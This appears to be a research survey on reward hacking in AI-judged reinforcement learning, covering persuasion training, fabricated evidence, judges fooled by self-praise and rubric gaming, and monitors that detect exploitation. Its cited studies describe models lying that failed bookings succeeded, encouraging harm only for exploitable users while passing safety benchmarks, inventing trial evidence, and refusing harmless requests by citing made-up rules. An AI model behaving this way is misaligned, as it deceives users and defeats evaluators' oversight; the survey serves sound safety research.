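All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, solved five to seven times in eight, no pattern became common, even at exposures as high as 9.4 rewards per step. The lowest exposure that led to exploitation on hard problems was 1.92.

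The likely reason is the way GRPO compares answers within a group. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*).

When the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, but when it accepts six, each gets about 0.54. An exploit that passes on a hard problem is often the only accepted answer in its group, so it receives all of the positive update. On an easy problem, it shares that update with several correct solutions.

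Training also penalizes a rejected exploit more on easy problems. In the group with six acceptances, each rejected answer gets about −1.6, compared with −0.35 in the group with one. On average, a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the group's other answers. At 61% acceptance, it gains where an eighth of answers pass but loses where three quarters do. Lyu and colleagues accounted for this with a refined score that subtracts the judge's average acceptance rate from the pattern's own. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, mainly because it gave lower scores to patterns on easy problems. The hard and easy sets came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

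The reference answers probably matter here too, because they let the judges reject most ordinary wrong answers, which kept the average low on hard problems. If a judge without a reference accepts many more wrong answers, both exploits and correct answers will stand out less. Easy prompts may therefore not be safe, or hard ones dangerous, with every judge.

### What this suggests about persuasive wording

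None of Lyu and colleagues' patterns was persuasive prose. Their detectors excluded any answer that contained real mathematical work, where one would expect to find an overconfident claim or an invented lemma. The idea that exposure applies to manipulation is therefore an inference, and nobody appears to have tested it directly.

The inference starts from frequency, because crude patterns were so rare that the researchers had to plant them, whereas language models write confident assertions and plausible justifications all the time. In an invented example, 30% of a policy's answers assert something without support. The judge accepts 35% of those answers and 22% of answers overall. A pattern's effect on training is roughly its frequency times how far its acceptance rate exceeds the average, which here is 0.30 × (0.35 − 0.22) = 0.039. For a crude pattern with a frequency of 2% and an acceptance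 rate of 61%, the same calculation gives 0.02 × (0.61 − 0.22) = 0.0078. The persuasive wording therefore has five times the effect of the crude pattern, even though its acceptance rate is much lower.

Newer judges may widen this difference. Lyu and colleagues didn't train against one judge from 2026 because, in their tests, it accepted each of the crude patterns they report for it at most 1.5% of the time. But current judges still accept some well-presented wrong answers.

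There are reasons to doubt this. As with plausible explanations, the judge's leniency largely cancels out if nearly every answer in a group is equally assertive. Persuasive wording also includes many devices, which differ in how often they appear and how much they affect the judge. Some are rare at first, like the self-praise that Wang and colleagues' policy took more than 450 steps to exploit. Fabricated citations may be similarly slow to spread if the starting policy seldom writes them. But they might spread faster if the policy's earlier training data contained a small amount of fabrication. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Khalifa and colleagues in which two of six models began to cheat within 100 steps after fine-tuning on data in which only 1.2% of examples contained cheating.

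Confident wording and detailed justification probably accompany correct answers more often than wrong ones at the start of training. If so, they resemble "Certainly" more than "python", and the results from Egashira and colleagues suggest that accuracy would level off too early without collapsing. That would be harder to notice than a policy that has started answering in stray symbols.

A developer could estimate the exposure of persuasive patterns before training in much the same way. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 sampled answers for each starting policy and set of problems, about 5% of the number in one training run. But they could identify their patterns with simple rules, whereas measuring how often a policy invents evidence requires someone to check the evidence.

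## Training runs that reward changing another model's mind

Several teams have trained language models to persuade. One model, the sender, argues for a conclusion to another, the receiver, and the sender's reward depends on whether the receiver accepts the conclusion. Ordinary RLAIF puts less direct pressure on the policy to persuade, since the judge scores the quality of an answer and nobody asks the policy to convince anyone. The experiments with crude patterns left open whether training also reinforces well-written fabrication. The persuasion runs show that it does, at least when the receiver can't check what it reads.

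### Simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the assistant learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted an AI therapist to approve of drug use or violence, and the model learned to encourage them. The model had already been through safety training, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training on the ratings.

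Every user in these runs rewarded bad behaviour, so the outcome isn't very surprising. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning harmful tactics could win their approval. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving well with everyone else. Ordinary users gave harmful replies a thumbs-down, so training suppressed such replies to them but not to the 2%. This model scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as before training.

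This kind of targeting requires knowing something about the listener. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on average across annotators. The same should hold for a panel of AI judges if the prompt doesn't reveal which judge will score the answer.

### Twenty voters played by one model

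*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used an audience that looks more like a panel. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches, election statements and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people, each with a different biography, chose between two versions, and the researchers trained the model on the version most of them preferred. A second training method also had the model predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the texts for misrepresentation, disinformation and similar problems.

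Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, a 188.6% increase that is the paper's most striking figure. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by as much as 57.1%, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. In one example, a pitch praised the "soft and flexible silicone material" of a watch case whose description didn't mention silicone. In Llama's social media posts, however, disinformation fell from 7.78% to as low as 5.53%.

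The results also depended on how El and Zou described the audience. When they replaced the biographies with profiles of demographic traits such as age, education and income, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose by an average of 18% and 19%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

GPT-4o-mini played all twenty people in both versions, so their votes were far from independent. A claim that GPT-4o-mini tends to accept could win a large majority whatever the biographies contained.

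Human participants preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. The gain carried over to people even though models matched human readers poorly when Chen and colleagues tested them on ChangeMyView arguments. Misrepresentation can explain little of the gain, because GPT-4o found it in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, compared with 2.3% before training.

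### Prosecutors with a fixed record

Fabrications are hard to count in open-ended debates, where a speaker may bring in any fact. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using 1,221 criminal trials heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. The sender acted as prosecutor and saw the list, while the receiver acted as juror and did not. After each of three rounds of argument, the juror stated the probability that the defendant was guilty.

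The senders were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with some further runs on a 14-billion-parameter version. The juror was always a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Wei and colleagues trained the senders with GRPO on 1,121 of the cases, using the reward

*r* = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 *f*,

where μ₀ is the juror's initial belief in guilt, μ₃ is its belief after the third round, and *f* is a score for following the required format. A neutral juror started at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. Nothing in the reward depended on whether the prosecutor's statements were true, although its instructions did ask it to be honest.

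With the stubborn juror, 100 training steps raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter sender and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The juror started at a 10% probability of guilt, so the largest possible shift was 0.9. After training, both senders raised that probability to about 96% on average.

Over the same 100 steps, fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. In one case about a stolen bag of clothes, the trained 4-billion-parameter model invented a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a pub, although the trial took place no later than 1913. The senders also distorted real evidence more often and became pushier, for example announcing that the evidence put the probability of guilt above 90%.

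These habits carried over to two tasks that weren't part of the training. In one, a seller persuades a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient. The number of fabrications by the 8-billion-parameter model more than doubled across these tasks.

The set-up made fabrication unusually easy. Wei and colleagues hid the list of evidence from the juror and told it that any evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true". A juror who accepts that should be persuaded by an invented confession. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding belief change can produce fabrication when the listener is trusting and can't check the evidence. An AI judge without search tools can't check a made-up citation either, but developers don't normally tell it to believe everything.

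### The juror as its own auditor

The model that played the juror also audited the arguments. For the audit, Wei and colleagues gave it the list of evidence and asked it to pick out claims that weren't on the list. It could then flag the kind of invented claims that had swayed it as a juror. That suggests the juror mainly lacked information, not ability, and that a panel of different jurors would have had much the same trouble without the list, though some might have been more suspicious.

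Because the same model serves as juror and auditor, a tactic it doesn't recognise as manipulative may both sway it as a juror and go uncounted in its audit. Wei and colleagues had doctoral students review the audits of 30 games, and the students agreed with 95% of the verdicts (kappa = 0.81). But they were reviewing verdicts the model had already given, which tends to raise agreement. The sample also contained no games by senders trained on belief shift alone, where there is the most fabrication.

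The count of fabrications is probably more reliable than the count of "misaligned strategies", which rose by more than 25%. Wei and colleagues sorted 42 persuasion strategies into 31 acceptable and 11 misaligned ones. The acceptable list includes time pressure and appeals to guilt or fear. The misaligned list includes "belief coercion", which covers even telling the juror what probability to assign. The prosecutor's instructions described the juror as updating its belief by Bayes' rule, so it isn't very worrying that the model started talking about probabilities.

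Each sender trained against a single receiver model. Wei and colleagues also tested the trained senders on a second juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found similar trade-offs between persuasion and misconduct, so what the senders learned wasn't specific to Qwen. But they didn't train any sender on rewards from several different receivers.

### Which tactics the reward favours

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games played by untrained senders and the stubborn juror to find out which strategies went with larger shifts in belief. They varied the instructions, sometimes telling the sender to use just one of the 42 strategies. They then removed the average effect of each case and each combination of sender and instructions before correlating the use of a strategy with the juror's final belief. Without this adjustment, the correlations would have been misleading, because some cases have stronger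 evidence and some instructions produce better arguments whatever the strategy.

Misrepresentation, belief coercion and fabrication were among the strategies with the strongest positive correlations. Logical argument and anchoring (setting an initial reference point for the listener) also had positive correlations. Honest argument was thus rewarded too, but nothing in the reward made the sender prefer it. These correlations don't prove that adding a fabrication to a given argument would have raised the juror's belief.

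The pattern fits the idea of exposure, although Wei and colleagues didn't calculate exposure. The senders fabricated about once per game before training, so GRPO had fabrications to reinforce from the first step.

A more sceptical juror led to more fabrication. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model fabricated in 73% of games against the neutral juror and in nearly all games against the stubborn one. The stubborn juror had instructions to require "overwhelming, decisive, corroborated evidence", which many of the real cases probably didn't contain. If that explains the difference, a developer who makes a judge demand more evidence without giving it a way to check that evidence may get more fabrication.

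### Deceiving the juror or failing to notice

Wei and colleagues call it deception when a sender makes a claim it knows has no support, and hallucination when the sender fails to recognise that the claim is unsupported. To separate the two, they collected 100 fabricated claims from each sender model at each of steps 0, 50 and 100 of training. They then asked senders from each of those stages whether the claims were true.

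One version of the test gave the sender the case and its evidence and asked directly about the claim. The other replayed the trial to just before the fabrication, then had the judge interrupt with a question that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully. In an 1804 murder case that arose from a ghost scare in Hammersmith, the question was whether it was true that no one had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing.

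Fabrications from later in training were easier to identify, so they had become more blatant. But when tested on the same fabrications, senders from later in training were worse at identifying them. All the senders made more mistakes in the middle of a trial than when asked directly. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrication occurred because the senders failed to recognize it, and that training made this failure more common.

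The answers given mid-trial are harder to interpret than the direct ones. A model playing a prosecutor might defend a claim because of its role, so a wrong answer could be further deception rather than confusion. The direct question largely avoids this problem, but it tests what the model can recognise when someone points to a claim, which may differ from what it notices while writing. Either way, a developer can't rely on the model to report its own fabrications, particularly after training.

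### Persuading by choosing what to reveal

Rewarding a model for changing another model's beliefs doesn't have to train it to be dishonest. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) starts from Bayesian persuasion, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In it, the sender can't lie but can choose what information the receiver gets.

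Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. A prosecutor who reveals everything wins 30% of the cases. Another prosecutor orders an investigation that, as the judge knows, incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. It incriminates 60% of defendants (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7). Half of them are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, which is twice as many convictions as the first prosecutor wins.

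But the judge's average belief hasn't moved. Belief in guilt is 50% in 60% of the cases and zero in the rest, which averages to the original 30%. The average belief of a rational judge with accurate expectations always stays where it started, no matter how cleverly the prosecutor selects the information. If the true rate of guilt in the Old Bailey experiment had been 10%, such a juror would have averaged 10% after hearing the arguments, not 96%.

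Cheng and You trained a small sender model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 2,700 debate topics. The receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, stated its position on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support, and the reward was how far it moved towards the sender's side. They used GRPO and an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The table shows the average movement after three rounds of argument.

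| Receiver | Before training | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The sender became more persuasive to receivers that weren't used in its training, so it hadn't just learned the quirks of one model. Some receivers were also much easier to persuade than others. Mistral shifted more in response to the untrained sender than Llama did in response to the trained one. After a single message, which is closer to what an AI judge usually sees, the trained sender shifted Llama by only 0.03 points but Mistral by about 1.4.

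Cheng and You report that training taught the sender to include more information and to express better-calibrated confidence. If they're right, this is the best counterexample to the Old Bailey result. But they support the claim with example transcripts and didn't measure how often the sender fabricated. They also used a language model to classify the arguments and found that models of various sizes relied mainly on evidence, credibility and impact, but an argument can be classified as "evidence" even if the evidence is invented.

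The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other. In the theory, the sender can't lie, but nothing enforced that rule in Cheng and You's training, and the reward, like the Old Bailey one, didn't depend on whether claims were true. Their sender may have stayed honest, perhaps because opinion topics leave more room for argument than a thin criminal case. It's hard to know without a record to compare its claims with.

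*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) adds rewards for changes in the receiver's belief during the conversation. Senders trained this way were more persuasive than senders rewarded only for the final outcome, and this again held with unfamiliar receivers. They learned to find out what the receiver thought before trying to change it, which a policy can't do when its judge reads only one finished answer.

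### Instructions, examples and better detection

Wei and colleagues tested several ways to keep the sender persuasive but honest. The simplest was to describe all 42 strategies in the instructions and forbid the misaligned ones. Before training, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for the 4-billion-parameter sender and 13.8% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning on 614 clean arguments helped more. Arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini led to reductions of 45.1% for the smaller sender and 16.4% for the larger one, while arguments the senders had written themselves led to reductions of 19.2% and 27.2%, respectively.

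Most of this benefit faded once training on belief shift began, although the senders that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini remained somewhat better behaved. In some cases, a sender's written reasoning identified the strategies that were off limits, but its argument used them anyway. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into their training data, the harmful behaviour decreased only a little, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But the model's scores on safety benchmarks improved, so a developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have thought the problem was under control.

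Senders may often fail to notice their own fabrications, but training them to recognise false claims barely changed how many misaligned strategies they used. Wei and colleagues added a second training objective in which the sender had to label claims as true or false. The claims included real evidence, paraphrased evidence, evidence with one detail changed, and the senders' own inventions, so that length and style wouldn't give the answer away. The senders became almost perfect at this task, but recognising fabrications didn't affect their reward for persuading the juror, so they had little reason to apply the skill.

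### Penalties and vetoes

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from it for each type of misaligned strategy that the auditor found in a game. Using a strategy then increased the reward only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. After 200 steps, the penalty had reduced misaligned strategies by 56.7% for the 4-billion-parameter sender and 55.3% for the 8-billion-parameter one. For senders that had first learned from GPT-5.4-mini's arguments, the reductions were 72.1% and 60.5%.

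The penalty also limited how persuasive the senders became. Belief shift rose by 27.3% and 26.0% under the penalty, compared with roughly 75% and 130% in the original runs. With the GPT-5.4-mini examples, the gains were somewhat higher, at 31.0% and 48.5%. Lower persuasiveness looks like a drawback in a courtroom game, but in RLAIF it may not be a loss if the judge's approval depended on fabrication. It would be a problem if the penalty also discouraged good arguments.

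Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, such as dictating the verdict. Fabrication and misrepresentation were harder to remove. One possible reason is that the penalty applied once per type of strategy, so after the first invented fact in a game, further inventions added no penalty. Another is that an auditor can detect pressure from the wording alone, but has to compare a claim with the record to find a distortion. A sender can also avoid the penalty by fabricating in ways the auditor misses.

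Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, penalised the effect on the listener instead of the tactic. They devised the house-viewing task, in which the seller knows the truth about five features of the house. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

(distance from the truth after the conversation − distance before it) / number of seller messages,

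where distance is the sum of the differences between the buyer's beliefs and the facts. If a house has no garage and the seller raises the buyer's belief in one from 0.5 to 0.9, that adds 0.4 to the distance. Unlike a count of false statements, the measure also catches true statements that mislead. It matched human ratings of deception better than four other measures, with a correlation of 0.79.

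A model trained with PPO to keep this measure low scored 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, 77.6% lower than the 0.49 of a standard instruction-tuned model. Its task reward was 0.40 instead of 0.53, though Abdulhai and colleagues describe the effect on task performance as small. Ordinary fine-tuning on filtered dialogues reached 0.25 and kept the task reward at 0.52, which may be a better trade-off. Training for task reward alone left misalignment at 0.44, about where the base model started, but it didn't improve task reward either, so it is weak evidence on whether a model can be trained to persuade successfully and stay honest.

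The main limitation is that the penalty can only be applied when the facts are known. Abdulhai and colleagues could compare the buyer's beliefs with a list of five features, and Wei and colleagues' auditor had the court record. Most tasks that need an AI judge don't come with a list or record like these.

Another option is to have a second model veto bad examples, which doesn't require a record. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before each round of training. They tried four versions of this veto, including one with a written set of principles and one with a five-point harm scale, and none was clearly best. The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but the therapy model could still learn that behaviour from borderline conversations that GPT-4o-mini let through.

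In the booking task, the vetoes stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. GPT-4o-mini often did not veto this, and a user would have found it harder to notice than a missing ticket.

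## Training runs that reward a favourable verdict

When nobody asks the policy to persuade, training reinforces persuasion only where it makes the judge's verdict more favourable. Several teams have continued this kind of training past the point where reward stops tracking quality, then examined what the policies wrote. Some policies learned to invent evidence. Others learned to write longer responses, or earned credit for points they had only partly made.

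### Human raters after RLHF

The best-known early evidence concerns human judges, not AI judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to write short programs and to answer questions about long stories, with an argument for each answer. During training, reward models scored the arguments, and two easy tests scored each program. Paid evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they could run the programs on their own tests.

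| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted | All outputs misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model (questions) | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Task-specific reward model (questions) | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Easy tests (programs) | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Accuracy barely changed, so the models had mostly become more convincing. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become careless. Both versions of the model made up evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained model supported one answer about open-access publishing with economic figures, and an evaluator agreed because the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often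 passed all the tests the evaluators wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious problems. The reward models never received the story, and the policy received a version cut so short that GPT-4o judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The policy could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could improve little except the argument.

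They reran the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they cut the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. This fits poorly with their summary, which attributes all of the hacking to the missing text. The newer policy or the added reasoning must have mattered too.

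Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and they accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead. The evaluators' error rates still hold for those particular models, but they are weak evidence of how often a model becomes misleading when it has a fair chance of being right.

A shopping assistant is a cleaner case, because it did have the facts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested models before and after training for user satisfaction. The user wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. When a small Llama model had information showing that the cheapest product lacked the feature, it claimed otherwise in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When the information was missing, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

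Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that it had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than less able to recognise it. The Old Bailey prosecutors, however, did become worse at recognising their own fabrications. The two experiments used different models and tests, so either pattern may be possible in RLAIF.

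The trained models came from *RLHS* (2025), which attributes this kind of behaviour to the timing of the feedback. Raters who score a conversation as soon as it ends don't yet know whether the product will meet their needs, so a false promise can please them as much as a true one. *RLHS* proposes simulating the purchase and its outcome before asking for a rating. The problem is the same whether the rater is a person or a language model, because a judge that scores how satisfying an answer is without learning its consequences rewards unfounded reassurance.

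### Judges that reason before scoring

If judges make fewer mistakes when they reason, training against a reasoning judge ought to be safer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this at Meta with a design like the one Gao and colleagues used. The "gold" judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of its scores. They then trained three small policies against those judges for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge score the results.

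Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly. Others reasoned first, and most of these had learned to reason by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning. The table shows how well several judges agreed with the gold judge before any policy trained against them, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
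| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| The same, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 4 billion, reasoning without imitation | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning with imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning with imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement on a fixed set of answers therefore poorly predicted what would happen in training. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but the policies trained against them behaved very differently. The large judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge slightly better than any reasoning judge did, and the policies still exploited it. Among judges that didn't reason, neither greater size nor a penalty on divergence from the starting model prevented the decline, though larger judges delayed it. Longer reasoning helped.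 Judges trained to write about 43 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning led to more hacking than those that wrote about 200, and judges that wrote nearly 1,000 gave the best results by the gold judge's scores.

Those scores were misleading. They rose slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, then rose sharply, and Liu and colleagues read the outputs to find out why. The Llama policy had learned to refuse harmless requests by citing a made-up rule, then to vouch for its own refusal. It did this consistently in the 100 examples they inspected. The gold judge gave the top score of 9 to a refusal to write an essay about good habits. The judge's instructions already contained safeguards against such tricks, and rewriting them to target this one didn't help.

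A judge that had played no part in the experiment also often preferred the outputs. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy beat the baseline model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons, level with DeepSeek-R1 and ahead of Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on a set of difficult prompts. But another Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86.2% on those prompts, close to the 86.8% scored by OpenAI's o3. This second policy used similar tricks, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat requirements the policy had invented as if they came from the user.

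This is strong evidence that an exploit can carry over to other judges, but the two policies based on Qwen models did less well on Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show that the exploit would work on judges from several developers. Both also date from 2025, and current judges may be harder to fool.

The reasoning judges probably led the policies to this exploit because they imitated the gold judge so closely. A judge that learns another model's reasoning can also learn its mistakes, and a policy that exploits those mistakes will then score well with both. Liu and colleagues had kept the gold judge out of policy training so that it could serve as a reference measure, but it also gave the exploit high scores, and they would have recorded the run as a success if they had not read the answers.

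### Credit for incomplete answers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical or science questions, each with its own rubric. In a test before training, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for the strong judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided the reference measure and took no part in the training.

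Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. Their "exploitation rate" is the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate in medicine also rose by about 25 points for two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained against the weak judge. The single judge that Kenton and colleagues used in mathematics deteriorated similarly.

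An exploitation rate can rise without any new exploitation, because a small, steady number of judge mistakes will form a growing share of the new credits once the policy stops improving. But the policy trained against the weak judge also later got worse on an outside measure, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The policy trained against the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

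Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake the judge had made:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had left unsaid, such as the reason for a recommendation.
- In 29.4%, the answer discussed the right topic or a related idea but didn't make the required point.

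In most of these mistakes, the judge overlooked an omission. A policy can benefit from them without arguing well or inventing anything. The weak judge made about seven times as many of them as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training.

The method could easily have missed persuasion, however. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 to name the structural requirement that the judge had failed to enforce, and told it to leave out all content. A confident tone or a made-up citation would have been hard to report under those instructions. The count also covers only credits that the panel rejected. If an answer met a criterion by inventing a fact, and the panel accepted the invention, the count would miss it.

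The same study offers a way to notice a declining run without a reference judge. The researchers show the policy the rubric and have it write answers. They then measure how probable those answers are, per token, when the policy sees only the question:

gap = average of [log *p*(answer | question) − log *p*(answer | question and rubric)].

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with the rubric in view. In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising until at or near the end of the run. The measure depends on the policy writing good answers when it can see the rubric. In the medical runs, even the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the rubric in view, about twice the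 highest score that training achieved without it.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained against the strong judge with answers from the untrained model. The three panel members preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

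| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' contents help explain the disagreement. Nearly all of their weight went to criteria that required something to be present, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% went to criteria about correctness or things to leave out. Presence criteria are easier to write, because nobody can list every false statement an answer should avoid. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

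The answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to nearly 5,800. Longer answers contained more claims, and so more false ones. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of criteria met (−0.01). The model seems to have padded its answers with text that contained ordinary errors, rather than fabricating more often. A patient would still find more false statements in the longer answers.

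The ratings without rubrics aren't a neutral measure of quality either. The instructions told the judges to pay special attention to false claims, and conciseness was one of the five qualities they had to score before giving an overall rating. A reader who wants thorough answers might care less about length. On HealthBench questions, where the difference in length was smaller, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. Factual correctness also fell less, but still by 0.42 points.

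Training against a stronger judge reduced the damage. In ratings by GPT-5.4, the overall decline in medicine was 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points. Improving the judge further would do little to reduce the remaining decline if the rubric doesn't penalise false or irrelevant material.

### Planted preferences and self-praise

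In these runs, a judge's various weaknesses are hard to separate. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem because they planted only one bonus in each run, for a feature such as self-praise. They recorded the bonus separately, so they could see the total reward rise while the ordinary rubric score levelled off or fell.

The policy never exploited the bonus for blessings on instruction-following tasks or the bonus for a set format on health questions, probably because it rarely wrote such things there. When it did exploit a bonus, the share of answers with the rewarded feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The set format spread more slowly. When the researchers asked the model to use it, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with 95–100% for the other features. How fast an exploit spreads therefore depends partly on how easily the policy can produce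 it, and a confident claim about one's own answer is very easy to produce.

Self-praise did the most harm on both tasks that the models had trained for. On a test of instruction following, the model trained without a bonus scored 33.3, and the one rewarded for self-praise scored 23.7. But the self-praising model did slightly better on Arena-Hard, scoring 10.5 against 8.5, and the researchers suspect that the AI evaluator there rewarded the same habits. Among the models trained on health questions, the self-praising one did worse on Arena-Hard, scoring 8.5 against 10.6, so the evidence for a shared preference is weak.

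The planted bonuses also made it possible to test whether a monitor reading the training logs could tell when exploitation began. An AI agent that compared early and late answers found the start in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. It could see the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. A single self-praising answer may look harmless, but the problem is easier to spot when the same phrase becomes more common from step to step.

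Self-praise also arises without a planted bonus. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes rubric training in which answers claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric, and the judge could give them high scores. At one checkpoint, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric score could not distinguish between them. The researchers regraded suspicious answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each criterion. This requirement should work well against empty assertions but less well against an invented study, which the judge can also quote.

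### How much of this is manipulation

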